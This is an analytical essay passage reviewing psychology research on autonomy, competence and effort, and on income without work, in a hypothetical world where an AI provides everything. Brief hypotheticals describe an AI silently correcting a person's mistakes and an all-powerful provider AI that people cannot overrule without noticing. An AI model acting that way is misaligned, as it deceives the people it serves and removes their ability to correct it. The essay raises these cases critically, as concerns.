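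Eighteen months later, Rodin and Langer reported that the first group was still doing better by nurses' ratings, and that 7 of its 47 members had died, compared with 13 of 44 in the other group. These results made the study famous, but Rodin and Langer had miscalculated, and they wrote in a correction that the difference in deaths was "only marginally significant" and called for a more cautious interpretation. *Did a crackpot give a keynote speech at last month's LeadingAge conference?*, an article in the trade publication McKnight's, quotes the correction and the psychologist James Coyne, who places the study among the flashy but flimsy experiments of its time.

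Even setting aside the deaths, the experiment is weak evidence. The researchers assigned each treatment to a whole floor, so any other difference between the floors could have produced the result. The World Database of Happiness, a catalogue of research findings, lists only 45 respondents and a non-response rate of 51 per cent. The treatment also combined several things, so the residents may have benefited from making choices, from having a plant that depended on them, or from hearing that somebody thought them capable. *Effects of a Control-Relevant Intervention on Nursing Home Residents' Perceived Competence* describes a later experiment of the same kind, in which residents who heard the message about responsibility felt more competent and had higher self-esteem afterwards. That experiment was very small, with 14 people in the comparison group.

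Richard Schulz ran a better-controlled experiment, also published in 1976, with 40 residents of a retirement home. University students visited three groups of residents over two months. The first group decided when the visits happened and how long they lasted, the second had no say but knew the times in advance, and the third got unannounced visits. A fourth group had no visits. The residents who controlled the visits had better health and mood than those with random visits or none, but the residents who only knew the schedule did just as well. They may have needed something to look forward to more than they needed control, and an AI could provide that by being predictable.

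The visits stopped when the study ended. Schulz and Barbara Hanusa checked on the residents two to three and a half years later. The two groups that had benefited had declined sharply, while the others had stayed much the same. With about ten people in each group, a few illnesses could explain much of this difference. The residents had also lost the visits themselves, not just their say over them. Still, the result is disturbing because it suggests that giving people control and then taking it away might leave them worse off than never giving it.

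Schulz and Hanusa thought that Langer and Rodin's residents might have kept their gains because they had learned to see themselves as responsible, and nobody later told them otherwise. Schulz's residents had a say only for as long as the researchers chose to continue the experiment.

### Freedom at the provider's pleasure

Political philosophers in the republican tradition (unrelated to the American party) think that people under this kind of control aren't free. Philip Pettit, the best-known of them today, asks us to imagine a slave whose kind master never gives him orders and lets him do as he likes. The master could still interfere whenever he wanted, and the slave could do nothing about it. Pettit says the slave is unfree because he lives under domination, which is another's power to interfere in his choices without having to answer to him.

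By this standard, everyone in Tegmark's benevolent dictatorship is unfree, including the man who happily follows his exercise plan. He is unfree even though the AI gives excellent reasons and would let him skip squats if he asked, and even though he wouldn't change a thing. By SDT's standard, though, he is about as autonomous as a person can be.

Deci and Ryan are partly answering a different question from Pettit's. They ask which experiences people need in order to be well, while he asks when one party's power over another is acceptable. Someone could be dominated and still be well. The choice experiments give this a little support, because participants in them benefited from having a choice even though the experimenter could have withdrawn it at any moment. But those participants were also free to leave the laboratory, which people could not do in a world run by an AI.

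Another of Pettit's arguments is harder for SDT to set aside. If being free only meant that nobody stopped you from doing what you wanted, a prisoner could free himself by learning to want to stay in his cell. That seems absurd, so freedom can't depend only on what people want. SDT faces a similar problem with endorsement. People under an all-powerful provider have good reason to come to like what it decides, since resenting its decisions would change nothing and make them unhappy.

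Deci and Ryan have a partial answer. Someone who accepts a rule out of fear has only introjected it, and should show signs of strain, such as anxiety or a lack of enjoyment. The residents in Tegmark's story who keep quiet because opposition would be suicidal are clearly under outside pressure. The answer works less well for people who grew up with the AI, have heard its reasons all their lives and sincerely agree with them. They would report their autonomy as fully satisfied, and it is hard to see what grounds the theory offers for saying they are mistaken.

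Republicans also think that domination changes how people behave. Those who depend on someone's goodwill learn to watch his moods, flatter him and keep their opinions to themselves. This is a psychological claim, and if it holds for life under an AI, the result would be frustrated autonomy in SDT's terms. But a patient and predictable AI has no moods to watch. People might be much more relaxed around it than around a human master, which would make its power easier to live with and easier to forget.

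Thomas Simpson, another philosopher, has argued that the republican standard is impossible to meet, because a large enough group of citizens could always band together and oppress the rest, whatever the law said. If the mere possibility of interference makes people unfree, nobody has ever been free. But people would be more exposed to a single AI that controls everything, because it needs nobody's cooperation, while an oppressive majority or army needs many people to cooperate, and some of them may refuse.

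Willing endorsement probably satisfies the need for autonomy as SDT defines it, at least while the provider stays kind and people can still question what it decides. But such endorsement is a poor basis for deciding how much power the provider should have. An AI that cared only about people's experience of autonomy would have no reason to let them overrule it, as long as they didn't notice they couldn't. And people who have let someone else decide for long enough may no longer know how to decide for themselves, so they might be unable to take back control even if the provider were willing to return it.

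## Competence when someone else does the work

The man with the exercise plan can leave every decision to the AI and still feel that the exercise is his own, as long as he agrees with the plan. But he can't become competent by agreeing to things. If a machine carried him up a hill, he might be happy about it and still not feel he was any good at climbing hills.

### What it takes to feel effective

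Suppose a woman's bicycle keeps slipping out of gear and she decides to fix it. Whether she feels competent afterward depends partly on how hard the repair is. It should stretch her ability but still be something she can master, which SDT researchers call an optimal challenge. Oiling the chain would be too easy, and rebuilding the gear hub might be beyond her. She also has to do something herself, such as tightening the cable, and the result has to depend on what she does, which it wouldn't if the gears were going to settle down anyway.

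She then needs feedback on whether the repair worked, which she can get by riding up the street. Finally, she has to be able to honestly take credit for the repair. If a friend stood behind her and pointed at each screw, she might conclude that the friend had fixed the bicycle.

*Designing Needs- and Attention-Aware AI Learning Tools for Engineering Education* (Shao, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) lists optimal challenge, clear structure and informative feedback as the conditions that foster competence according to self-determination theory (SDT). Competence also requires people to believe that they had an effect, because they can't feel effective otherwise. This fits early experiments in which praise raised people's interest only when they felt responsible for doing well.

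### Finishing, correcting and advising

An AI could help with the bicycle in several ways, with very different effects on her sense of competence. If a robot repairs it overnight, she has done nothing to take credit for, and the working gears give her feedback about the robot's competence rather than her own. It may be worse if she struggles for an hour before the robot takes over and finishes in a minute, because she also learns that she couldn't do it.

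Suppose instead that she tightens the wrong cable, and the robot secretly fixes the mistake after she goes to bed. She had a suitable challenge and did the work herself, and in the morning the gears shift smoothly. But they would have shifted smoothly whatever she did. She will probably feel as competent as if she had succeeded, and because SDT defines competence as an experience, it is hard to say that her need is unmet. However, she will make the same mistake next time and need the robot again. If she finds out, she will have reason to doubt all her other repairs.

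Advice from an AI can leave room for a person to exercise competence. If she is fixing a bicycle, the AI might tell her that slipping gears usually mean a slack cable and let her work out the rest. She still has something to master, and she can fairly say that she fixed the bicycle with some help. But if the AI tells her which screw to turn, in which direction and how far, it has removed most of the challenge, and she does little more than follow instructions.

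With mental work, advice can turn into finishing the job even more easily. Someone still has to repair a bicycle after an AI explains how, but the AI can finish a sum just by stating the answer. So when people use a chatbot for schoolwork or programming, they largely decide whether it advises them or does the work for them.

### After the AI leaves

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised experiments with a total of 1,222 people. In the first, participants worked through 15 fraction problems. One group had an AI assistant in a sidebar for the first 12. The researchers had already given it the solutions, so a participant could type "answer?" and copy the reply. The assistant was then removed without warning, and everyone did the last three problems alone.

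People who had used the assistant solved 57 per cent of those three problems, compared with 74 per cent in the group that had worked alone throughout. They also skipped 20 per cent, compared with 11 per cent. Wrong answers carried no penalty and pay didn't depend on performance, so Liu and colleagues treat skipping as a sign that someone had stopped trying.

The researchers point out a flaw in that experiment. They had excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people with the assistant could pass this test by copying its answers. The rule removed about a quarter of the people working alone and only 3 per cent of those with the assistant, so more of the weaker participants stayed in the AI group.

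In the second experiment, Liu and colleagues tested everyone's ability before the AI appeared, and the gap was smaller than in the first. Among 585 people, those given the assistant solved 71 per cent of the final problems and the others solved 77 per cent, a difference of 0.20 standard deviations. Those given the assistant skipped 10 per cent and the others 7 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The researchers report a similar pattern in a third experiment, on reading comprehension. These effects are small, but the sessions lasted only 10 to 15 minutes.

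How people used the assistant seemed to matter more than whether they had it. In the second experiment, 61 per cent of the people with the assistant said they had mainly asked for answers. They later solved 65 per cent of the problems, while people who had asked for hints or clarifications solved 76 per cent, almost the same as the group with no AI. One would expect this result if answers replace a person's own work while hints still require it.

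But the participants chose how to use the AI, so the groups may have differed from the start. The 37 people who said they hadn't used it did much the same work as the group with no AI, yet solved 89 per cent of the final problems. They were probably more able or determined to begin with, though the short pretest didn't detect it. The same could be true of the people who asked for hints.

An earlier experiment by Bastani and colleagues, which Liu and colleagues cite, gives firmer evidence on this point. High school students who practised maths with the AI model GPT-4 did worse when they later worked without it. A version that guided students through the problems still did some harm, but less.

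Performance is only indirect evidence about the need for competence, since people can do badly and feel fine. Wu and colleagues looked at feelings in four experiments published in *Scientific Reports* in 2025. According to Fortune (2025), 3,500 participants did ordinary work tasks, such as drafting an email or writing a Facebook post. When people went from working with generative AI to working alone, they reported 11 per cent less intrinsic motivation and 20 per cent more boredom. This may partly be a contrast effect, since writing an email without help probably seems duller to someone who has just watched an AI write one in seconds, whether or not the AI made her feel less capable.

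These experiments measure people after they lose the AI, while an AI that provided everything would presumably remain available, so people might never have to solve problems alone. The results are still relevant because anyone who wanted to do something herself would have to choose the slow way, and even brief help seems to make that less appealing.

### A semester of prompting

In *Surrendering and Reclaiming Judgment*, Cassee, Akirmak and colleagues (2026) followed people for much longer. They studied 43 software students at the University of Victoria in Canada who spent a semester building web applications in teams. The teachers encouraged them to use AI. The researchers surveyed the students three times and held focus groups with eight of the teams at the end.

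Every team succeeded in delivering a system, but some students took little pleasure in it. Cassee and colleagues call such work hollow. In one focus group, a student said that prompting for four months was pointless. Another agreed, saying they had no pride in the work and that making the software "just felt kind of empty". A third said that the work didn't feel like their own.

These complaints fit the account of competence fairly well. The software worked, but the students didn't feel they had made it, so they couldn't take credit for it. One described the process as asking for code by magic, with no sense of being able to create it themselves. Another said nobody on the team felt they knew more than the AI, so they saw no reason not to trust it.

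The students also had experiences that come close to silent correction. One said that when you tell the AI to carry out a design, it simply completes it, and you don't see what was wrong with the design. Another said the AI kept working around old flaws in the code that the team didn't know about until they ran into them. If a more capable AI had worked around the flaws well enough that nobody ran into them, the students would have had no reason to question their designs.

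Cassee and colleagues had no comparison group working without the AI, so it is hard to tell how much of the emptiness came from using it. Some students thought the project had no purpose, the early deadlines were tight, and 20 of the 43 had never done any web development. The AI also made mistakes that left teams going from one error message to the next, and a better AI would have spared them this frustration. But the students who felt no pride complained about how little they had done themselves, and a better AI would have left them even less to do.

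Milton, Ajmani and colleagues (2026), in *Always Want to Use it for Everything*, collected written accounts from 290 Americans aged 18 to 25 who used chatbots at least once a week. About a quarter, 74 people, agreed that they felt dependent on chatbots. One, a programmer, used to write all of their code but now let AI write large parts of it, and said their skills had begun to fade as they spent more time reviewing. Another felt almost helpless facing a new problem without a chatbot, despite knowing they could learn without one.

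Some of these users had trouble working out how good they were. One wondered whether they really had the skills they thought they did, or only "false security from my chatbot usage". Another was getting better grades by having AI do schoolwork, but said they were learning less. Grades normally give students feedback on their own ability, but this student's grades partly reflected the chatbot's work.

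These accounts can't show that chatbots caused the self-doubt, because people who already doubt themselves may use chatbots more. Nobody tested whether the users' skills had declined. The questionnaire also asked about dependence, which would tend to bring out complaints. Still, the dependent users agreed more strongly than the others that they used chatbots to improve their abilities, so they were not simply people who didn't care about being capable.

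### Help that makes people feel able

By contrast, *Generative AI an academic equalizer?* cites several reviews that link generative AI to higher motivation among university students, and experiments in which AI-assisted teaching raised motivation more than conventional teaching did. One plausible reason is that immediate help makes a task seem manageable. A student who is stuck on the same equation for hours doesn't get much experience of competence either.

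Shao and colleagues asked 206 engineering students at a large American university how chatbots affected their psychological needs. The greatest benefit the students reported was relief from competence frustration. They reported more relief if they felt more of this frustration in their studies or had trouble paying attention, and less if they were more confident about handling academic work.

On average, students rated even this benefit only 3.02 on a scale from 1 to 5, where 3 is neutral. They rated the benefit to autonomy 2.96 and the benefit to relatedness 2.52. The typical student neither agreed nor disagreed that chatbots relieved the frustration, although some clearly felt that they did.

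Relief from frustration also isn't the same as satisfaction. If a student dreads circuit analysis and a chatbot does the assignment, she may feel much better without feeling any more able to analyse a circuit. Her need for competence would have gone from frustrated to unfulfilled. That is an improvement, and it could be an important one for a student close to giving up. But the scores Shao and colleagues analysed measure only relief, so they can't show how many students went on to feel capable.

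Cassee and colleagues cite a small experiment with less encouraging results. Choudhuri and colleagues gave 22 students three short software tasks. Students who used ChatGPT felt no more capable than those who used traditional resources, and were more frustrated.

AI tutoring looks more promising. *Can a Robot Really Care About Me?* (Vu, Shi and Hsu, 2026) gave 27 beginning computer science students two sessions of tutoring by text chat. The students read short pieces of Python code and explained in plain English what each one did. They believed one tutor was a human and the other an AI, but the same person played both.

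This tutor left the work to the student. It began with vague hints and gave more explicit ones only if the student stayed stuck, let students choose how hard the next problem would be, and praised them for solving one without help. The median score for competence satisfaction was 10 out of 12, whichever tutor the students thought they had. One student said they felt more accomplished when they were told an answer was close and had to find the missing part alone. Others found the hints vague or repetitive.

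Since the "AI" was a person, the experiment doesn't show what a real AI tutor would do. It also had no group without a tutor, so it can't show that the tutoring raised anyone's sense of competence. Believing that their help came from a machine apparently didn't make the students feel less capable, but with only 27 students, Vu and colleagues could have missed a small difference. They also cite two studies in which students in classes that used AI reported more satisfaction of both competence and autonomy than students in classes that didn't.

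### Why the findings differ

Much of the disagreement probably comes from differences in what the AI did. The assistant in the fraction experiments gave the full solution to anyone who asked, while the tutor in the Python sessions held answers back for as long as possible. Unsurprisingly, people gave up more easily after using the assistant and felt capable after using the tutor. Who does the work also seems to matter for employees. According to *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence Usage on Affective Work Well-Being*, they find working with AI more satisfying and meaningful when they take an active part in decisions and remain accountable for the outcome.

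People's prior ability also matters, because it determines what counts as an optimal challenge. An AI that breaks a task into steps can bring it within reach of someone who finds it far too hard, but the same help may take away the part that a more capable person would have enjoyed. Shao and colleagues connect their results to a known pattern in teaching, in which guidance that helps beginners does little for advanced learners and can even hold them back. *Designing human and generative AI collaboration* similarly reports that people who had only a passive role in the early creative work of writing could end up less satisfied and produce worse work, and that the stronger writers may have lost the most.

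Among the software students, though, the more knowledgeable ones often coped better with AI. One such student gave the AI only tasks they already knew how to do, and caught its mistakes. One team let AI write nearly everything until the project failed badly. The team then spent three hours together watching tutorials on the software they were using, and relied on AI much less afterwards. So a skilled person seems to gain less from help and to have more to lose if the AI takes over, but also to be better at preventing that.

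Apparently, though, a person can know enough to judge what an AI produces and still get little satisfaction from judging it. The student who called four months of prompting pointless had used the same technology in an earlier job, and reported reviewing and understanding all the code the AI wrote. That student had kept more control of the work than many classmates had.

Time pressure also affects how people use help. Cassee and colleagues report that when the teachers relaxed the deadlines, one student used the extra time to research things instead of asking the AI to do them. People provided for by an AI might be better off than today's students in this respect, because without deadlines or grades they could ask for a hint and spend all week on it. It is less clear that they would, since many participants in the fraction experiments asked for answers even though they had nothing to gain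 from correct ones.

The way researchers ask the question probably also explains some of the differences. After each phase of the software project, nearly all the students agreed on a questionnaire that AI had saved time or helped them reach their goals. Students expressed the shame and emptiness only when they could use their own words. Similarly, Milton and colleagues found that even users who called themselves dependent on AI disagreed, on average, with the statements on existing scales for AI dependence. Studies with fixed questions may therefore miss some of the harm, while focus groups may exaggerate it, because one student's complaint can encourage others to complain.

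All of this evidence comes from people for whom AI is still new. The fraction experiments lasted minutes and the software project one semester, so they can't show how people would feel after decades of AI help. The effects might grow as skills fade, or people might learn to use AI in ways that leave them enough to do, as some of the students began to.

These people could also turn the AI down. One software student refused to use it for the entire project and said they loved coding and understood code only by working through it themselves. The student thought it unfair that the course more or less required AI to finish on time. If an AI provided everything, this student could write code by hand for as long as they liked. But the AI could always produce better code in a moment, so the student would need a reason to write code other than someone needing it.

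## Why effort adds value and meaning

Effort could itself be a reason to do something. People often care more about things they worked hard for, and some take up chess or mountaineering although nobody needs them to. Yet people also tend to avoid effort when they can get the same result without it. The psychologist Michael Inzlicht and his colleagues called this the effort paradox in 2018.

An AI that removed the need for effort would benefit people if effort is only a burden, but they might get less out of everything it gave them if effort is part of what makes things worth having.

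### Thinking hard is unpleasant

*The Unpleasantness of Thinking* (David, Vassena and Bijleveld, 2024) pooled 170 studies in which people did a mental task and then filled in the same questionnaire. According to *New study confirms* (Dolan, 2024), one question asked how hard they had to work, and another how insecure, discouraged, irritated, stressed and annoyed they had felt. The studies covered 358 tasks and 4,670 people, including American physicians, Indian fighter pilots and Japanese students.

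Tasks that took more effort were also more unpleasant, and the link was very strong. David and colleagues tested 15 factors that might weaken it, but only the study's location made a detectable difference, with a somewhat weaker link in studies from Asia. Effort seemed just as unpleasant when people had some control over how they did the task, got feedback or worked with others, although self-determination theory predicts more enjoyment under those conditions.

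David and colleagues suggest that people enjoy chess despite the effort, because winning, improving and feeling capable can outweigh the strain of thinking. If so, an AI that provided the same benefits without the strain would be better than chess. But it is hard to see how anyone could feel she had mastered a difficult game without having to think.

Grund, Roelle and Schmid (2026), in *Is thinking inherently unpleasant?*, object that the question about effort measures how difficult a task was, not how intensely people thought. They add that the tasks may not have included any thinking people started on their own initiative. This matters because having some control over an assigned task is different from having decided to do it. For example, a pilot assigned to a flight simulator may choose how to scan his instruments without having chosen to be there.

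Feelings of effort and discomfort can also vary separately. In *Mental effort and discomfort*, people rated both during a demanding memory task. Changes in the two were only moderately correlated, and discomfort, but not effort, predicted whether people were willing to repeat the task. So people may be avoiding the unpleasantness that usually comes with effort rather than the effort itself.

### When the alternative is doing nothing

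Most research on avoiding effort compares a hard task with an easier one. In *Do Humans Prefer Cognitive Effort Over Doing Nothing?*, Wu, Ferguson and Inzlicht instead offered people a choice between a mental task and no task at all, in 12 experiments with 1,225 participants. In a pilot study, people chose a hard sum over an easy one 39 per cent of the time. When the alternative was to do nothing, people chose the same hard sum about 60 per cent of the time.

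Two of the experiments offered a choice close to the one people would face with a highly capable AI. Participants could name the colour of the letters in a word that spelled out a different colour, or watch the computer do it for them. They chose to do it themselves 63 per cent of the time in one experiment and 67 per cent in the other.

The preference for effort was small across all 12 experiments, and it disappeared when the researchers changed their rules for excluding participants. People also chose effort less often as the experiments went on. In a laboratory version with 100 rounds, they chose the task over doing nothing only 40 per cent of the time.

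The researchers also excluded 780 people who admitted to doing something else during the experiment, such as looking at their phones. Someone an AI provided for would have far better entertainment than a phone, so her only options would rarely be effort and boredom.

### Boxes, frogs and Lego

The best-known evidence that effort adds value is in *The IKEA Effect* (Norton, Mochon and Ariely, 2012). The researchers asked some students to assemble a plain IKEA storage box and gave others the same box already assembled. Each student then offered a price for the box. The researchers drew a random price, and anyone who had offered at least that much bought the box, so students had no reason to lie about what it was worth to them. Students who had built the box offered 78 cents on average, and the others offered 48 cents.

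In another experiment, students new to origami folded frogs and cranes. They offered 23 cents for their own work, while other students offered 5 cents for it. Students shown origami by experienced folders offered 27 cents, so the beginners valued their own work almost as highly as other people valued expert work. Beginners in a small follow-up also expected other students to bid about as much as they did, which suggests they no longer recognized how poor their frogs were.

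Effort added little value if people took apart what they had built or left it unfinished. Students who built a small Lego set offered 84 cents for it and 42 cents for their partner's set. Students who built a set and then took it apart offered 43 cents for their own and 29 cents for their partner's, a gap that could easily be due to chance. In the last experiment, students who had to stop two steps before finishing an IKEA box offered 59 cents for it, compared with $1.46 from students who had finished.

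The direction of the effect in these experiments is more believable than its size. The experiments were small, with 52 people in the first and 39 in the last, and builders in the last offered nearly twice as much for a box as builders in the first. An unfinished box is also worth a little less to anyone, because the buyer has to finish it.

### Working for free food

Some animals will work for food even when the same food is freely available nearby, a behaviour called contrafreeloading. According to *Contrafreeloading Indicating the Behavioural Need to Forage*, Jensen first described it in rats in the 1960s, and researchers have since found it in species including giraffes, grizzly bears, crows and Siamese fighting fish.

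In *Goats work for food in a contrafreeloading task* (2020), Rosenberger, Simmler and colleagues gave 57 goats a choice between two doors. A goat could put its muzzle through the open door to get a piece of uncooked pasta, or slide the closed door open to get the same. Dairy goats chose the closed door about 43 per cent of the time. Dwarf goats chose it 30 per cent of the time at first and 53 per cent by the tenth trial. The goats showed little or no preference for working, but if they had cared only about saving energy, they would always have chosen the open door.

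Not every species prefers to work for food it could have for free. Cats don't, according to *Domestic cats prefer freely available food over food that requires effort* (Delgado, Han and Bain, 2021). *Domestic pet dogs do not show a preference to contrafreeload* reports that dogs are willing to work for food but don't prefer to. Rosenberger and colleagues say that nobody has reported contrafreeloading in animals living in the wild.

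One explanation is that animals work to learn where food might be in future. *Working for food is related to range use in free-range broiler chickens* describes a finding that fits this explanation. Gerbils prefer hard-to-reach food when the food is hidden, but take the easy food when they can see both. Another explanation, from Robert White, is that animals like having an effect on their surroundings.

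The two explanations have different implications for people who are provided with everything. A supply known to be permanent would remove the reason to work if animals work for information about food, but not if they work because they like having an effect.

### Effort and meaning

The price someone would pay for a box is weak evidence of whether building it felt meaningful. Campbell, Wang and Inzlicht (2025, *Cognition*) varied how much effort people had to put into a task and measured how meaningful they found it. According to *Against frictionless AI* (Zohar, Bloom and Inzlicht, 2026), people saw more purpose and meaning in a task when the researchers made it harder, even if it was objectively pointless. Because the researchers set the difficulty, the result can't be explained by people trying harder at things they already found meaningful.

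Meaning seemed to rise with effort up to a point and then fall, which Zohar and colleagues describe as an inverted U. People also found prose more meaningful when they had written it themselves than when ChatGPT had helped. They wanted as much money for their own mediocre writing as for the more polished AI version, which resembles the result for the origami frogs.

It is a little worrying that people found more meaning in a pointless task because it was harder. They may have been mistaken. If so, we can learn from the finding how people judge their activities, but little about which activities are worth doing.

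### Why effort might have this effect

Suppose a woman fixes the slipping gears on her bicycle and grows fonder of it. There are at least four possible explanations, and they lead to different predictions about a world where a robot could always have done the repair for her.

She may be justifying the effort to herself. She spent an unpleasant afternoon on the bicycle, so she concludes that it must be worth a lot to her. In a 1959 experiment by Elliot Aronson and Judson Mills, women who went through a severe initiation to join a discussion group liked the group more than women who went through a mild one or none. If effort were never necessary, this effect should survive and might even grow, because the woman could not justify her afternoon by saying the work was needed. But the effect would be a poor reason to preserve effort, since it makes people overrate what they have without making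 it better.

She may instead have learned to like effort. Robert Eisenberger's theory of learned industriousness holds that effort that repeatedly leads to rewards becomes rewarding itself. *Training Willpower* explains this as ordinary conditioning. In one of Eisenberger's experiments, which David and colleagues describe, five rats had to run back and forth along an alley five times for each reward, and five others had to do it only once. The first group later put more effort into an unrelated task, pressing a lever.

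There is similar evidence in people. Technology Networks' *When Cognitive Effort Becomes Enjoyable* describes an experiment with 121 participants in which researchers measured effort through heart activity and rewarded one group for how hard they tried. This training made people more willing to exert themselves on a new task that they knew carried no reward. *The pleasure of effort* (Kraus, Mlynski and colleagues, 2025) found that after similar training, people showed more activity in a muscle used for smiling once they had finished an unrewarded task.

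This explanation makes the most pessimistic prediction. Learned rewards usually fade when they stop leading to anything. If people got everything they wanted whether or not they tried, adults might gradually lose their taste for effort, and children might never acquire it.

A third possibility is that the repair made the woman feel competent. Norton and colleagues favour a combination of this and self-justification, because it explains why people had to finish the box. She could still feel competent with a robot idle in the shed, though perhaps less so if she compared herself with it. But effort doesn't always make people feel more competent. In an experiment in *Deriving Mental Energy From Task Completion*, people who did the most effortful version of a task felt slightly less competent than those who did the easiest, perhaps because struggling made them think they were bad at it.

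Finally, the ride home may feel good simply because the repair was so unpleasant, just as a warm house feels better after a walk in the rain. The psychologist Thomas Zentall has proposed this kind of contrast to explain why animals prefer rewards that follow hard work. If contrast is the explanation, it shouldn't matter whether the unpleasantness was necessary or achieved anything. An AI that removed all discomfort would then make its gifts less enjoyable, but it could fix that by adding some unrelated discomfort beforehand, such as a cold shower.

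None of these explanations fits all the evidence. If self-justification were the whole explanation, students who built a Lego set and took it apart should have valued it more than those who only built it, because they had done more work, but they didn't. Self-justification also seems too sophisticated for starlings, which, as Norton and colleagues mention, prefer food that took effort to get. Contrast does not easily explain why finishing matters so much, since people who stop early are also relieved of the work.

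In *Effort paradox redux*, Inzlicht, Campbell and Saunders (2025) also consider the possibility that effort only appears to have value, because people feel good about an outcome and wrongly credit the effort. If so, people might be just as happy to be given the outcome. But students who received a finished IKEA box offered less for it than those who built one. The outcome the builders enjoyed may have been their own success in building the box, which an AI can't give them.

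### The case against frictionless AI

Zohar and colleagues use findings like these to argue that AI could make life too easy by removing friction, by which they mean difficulty in pursuing a goal, often accompanied by frustration and corrective feedback. They think that a moderate amount of friction helps people learn, stay motivated and find meaning. They illustrate this with a hiker who climbs to a summit while others take a chairlift. Everyone reaches the same place, but only the hiker gets the benefits of the climb. Similarly, they argue that an AI companion may relieve the loneliness that would otherwise push someone to call a friend.

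They raise the objection that washing machines also remove effort, yet hardly anyone wants to give them up. They reply that AI is different because it takes over intellectual and creative work and removes nearly all the friction. They say a washing machine removes only tedious or insurmountable obstacles that do little for learning or meaning.

This reply is not very convincing. The hiker's effort is physical, and so is assembling a box, so the benefits of effort can't be limited to intellectual work. And if making a pointless task harder gives it more meaning, it is unclear why scrubbing shirts by hand wouldn't add meaning too. Scrubbing may be past the top of the inverted U, but unless someone can say in advance where the top is, the curve can be made to fit any technology one likes or dislikes.

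Zohar and colleagues also predict a vicious cycle, in which people feel their efforts are inadequate next to the machine's, so they try less, lose motivation and depend on AI even more. Nikolova, Milanova and Wang (2026), in *When AI Does the Work*, provide some evidence on the first step. They asked 1,511 Americans and 2,117 Dutch people to judge three slogans for a campaign to get people to drink more water. Everyone saw the same slogans, but some participants were told that an AI had written them and others that a professional had.

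People who thought the slogans came from an AI found the task slightly less meaningful, by 0.07 standard deviations. They were also 13 per cent less likely to contribute a slogan, mainly because of the Dutch participants. But they rated the supposed AI slogans as worse, so they probably weren't declining because they felt outclassed. Nikolova and colleagues also cite an experiment in which an AI label made people work harder on a follow-up task. People seem to respond to who else is doing the work, but there is no evidence here of a cycle.

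The larger problem is that the argument doesn't show that effort must be necessary to add value. The hiker's climb has whatever value it has even though she could have taken the chairlift, and the same goes for running a marathon, another of Zohar and colleagues' examples. Nobody needed the origami frogs, and the researchers could have handed every student a finished box. If effort adds value in these cases, it does so without being necessary. In *Effortful leisure is a source of meaning in everyday life*, Campbell, Depow and colleagues (2025) even ask whether hard hobbies could make up for some of the meaning people lose as they work less.

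The experiments also don't show that effort has to be chosen, because the researchers assigned most of it. To find out whether necessity adds anything, researchers would have to give people equally hard tasks and vary only whether somebody needed them to do the work. Raising a child is the only example Zohar and colleagues mention in which somebody clearly needs the person to do the work. It may be more meaningful than a marathon for that reason, but they don't compare the two.

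Necessity could still matter because it gets people to start. Zohar and colleagues report that people say they prefer ease but rate lives of effortful engagement as more desirable. Someone who would be glad to have climbed a hill may still take the chairlift every morning, because the effort comes before the satisfaction. If there were no lift, she would climb because she had to. If an AI provided everything, she could still climb, but she would have to decide to do it each time.

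The hiker's willingness to make a climb she doesn't have to make may also depend on how she grew up. Zohar and colleagues are fairly relaxed about older people using AI to save time, because they have already learned to persevere, and worry more about young people, who haven't. Nearly everyone in these experiments grew up when effort was often the only way to get things. If Eisenberger is right that people learn to value effort from its rewards, the hiker may enjoy the climb partly because she often needed effort to get what she wanted in the past.

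## What happens to people whose income no longer depends on work

The people who built boxes and did sums in the experiments on effort still had to earn a living. Other studies have followed people who received a lot of money, lost their work, or got a job that somebody had created for them. An AI that provided everything might bring all three changes to the same person. It would meet her material needs, leave her with no necessary work, and perhaps then look for something for her to do. These changes have had quite different effects, so it helps to take them separately.

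### Getting the money

Lotteries are useful for this question because winners get rich by chance. Lindqvist, Östling and Cesarini (2020), in *Long-Run Effects of Lottery Wealth on Psychological Well-Being*, surveyed 3,362 Swedish lottery players 5 to 22 years after the draw. They compared people who had won large prizes with similar players who had won less or nothing. The prizes totaled $277 million, and most of the informative comparisons involved prizes between $100,000 and $800,000.

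Each $100,000 won raised life satisfaction by 0.037 standard deviations, or about 0.07 points on a scale from 0 to 10. The gain showed no sign of fading over the years. Winners were more satisfied mainly with their finances. The effects on happiness and mental health were less than half as large and could easily have been due to chance.

Lottery winners cut back their work only modestly. Some won a monthly payment of between $1,400 and $7,000 for 10 to 50 years, which is much like a guaranteed income, and they don't seem to have cut back more than those who won a lump sum.

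*The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial, run with the research organisation OpenResearch, of 3,000 people on low incomes in Texas and Illinois. For three years, 1,000 of them, picked at random, received $1,000 a month, and the others received $50 a month. The larger payment was worth about 40 per cent of an average participant's household income, and nobody had to do anything to get it.

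People who got the larger payment worked one to two hours a week less than those who got the smaller one, and their partners cut back by about the same amount. Their labour market participation was 3.9 percentage points lower. They spent most of the extra time on leisure, and no measurable part of it on child care, exercise or improving themselves. They reported higher well-being than the other group in the first year, but not in the second or third. The first year overlapped with the pandemic, when extra money may have been an unusual relief.

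A German trial that paid people €1,200 a month for three years produced lasting gains in well-being. WU Vienna's *Long-term study finds stable labor supply and lasting gains in well-being* (2026) also reports little withdrawal from work. According to the broadcaster DW, recipients kept working 40 hours a week on average, but they were more likely than the comparison group to change jobs and to begin studying. Recipients also felt more autonomous, which would make sense if the money let them leave jobs they disliked. It isn't clear why the gains in well-being lasted in Germany but faded in the United States.

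Money did people no obvious harm in any of these cases. But most still had a job or could look for one, and few had enough to stop working for good. A typical Swedish player could expect a household income of roughly $1.4 million over the rest of his life, several times the size of most of the large prizes.

More people might stop working if the payment replaced their whole salary. *AI Takes the Meaning First* (SmarterArticles, 2026) reports on a survey of 8,234 adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India, which the polling organisation More in Common ran for the researcher Julian Jacobs. One in five workers said they would refuse to leave their job even for a guaranteed income of 120 per cent of their salary, so most did not rule out leaving. Because the offer was hypothetical, some people may have refused because they doubted that the income would last, and some of those who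 would accept might regret it after a year at home.

### Losing the work

The classic study of people without work comes from Marienthal, an Austrian village where most residents lost their jobs when its only factory closed in the Great Depression. In a 1933 book, Marie Jahoda, Paul Lazarsfeld and Hans Zeisel sorted the villagers into the unbroken, the resigned, the desperate and the apathetic. People borrowed fewer books from the library, although they had far more time to read. *The Psychosocial Value of Employment* (Hussam, Kelley and colleagues, 2022) quotes a woman who wanted the factory back, and not only for the wages, and who said that "one isn't really alive" alone between one's own four walls.

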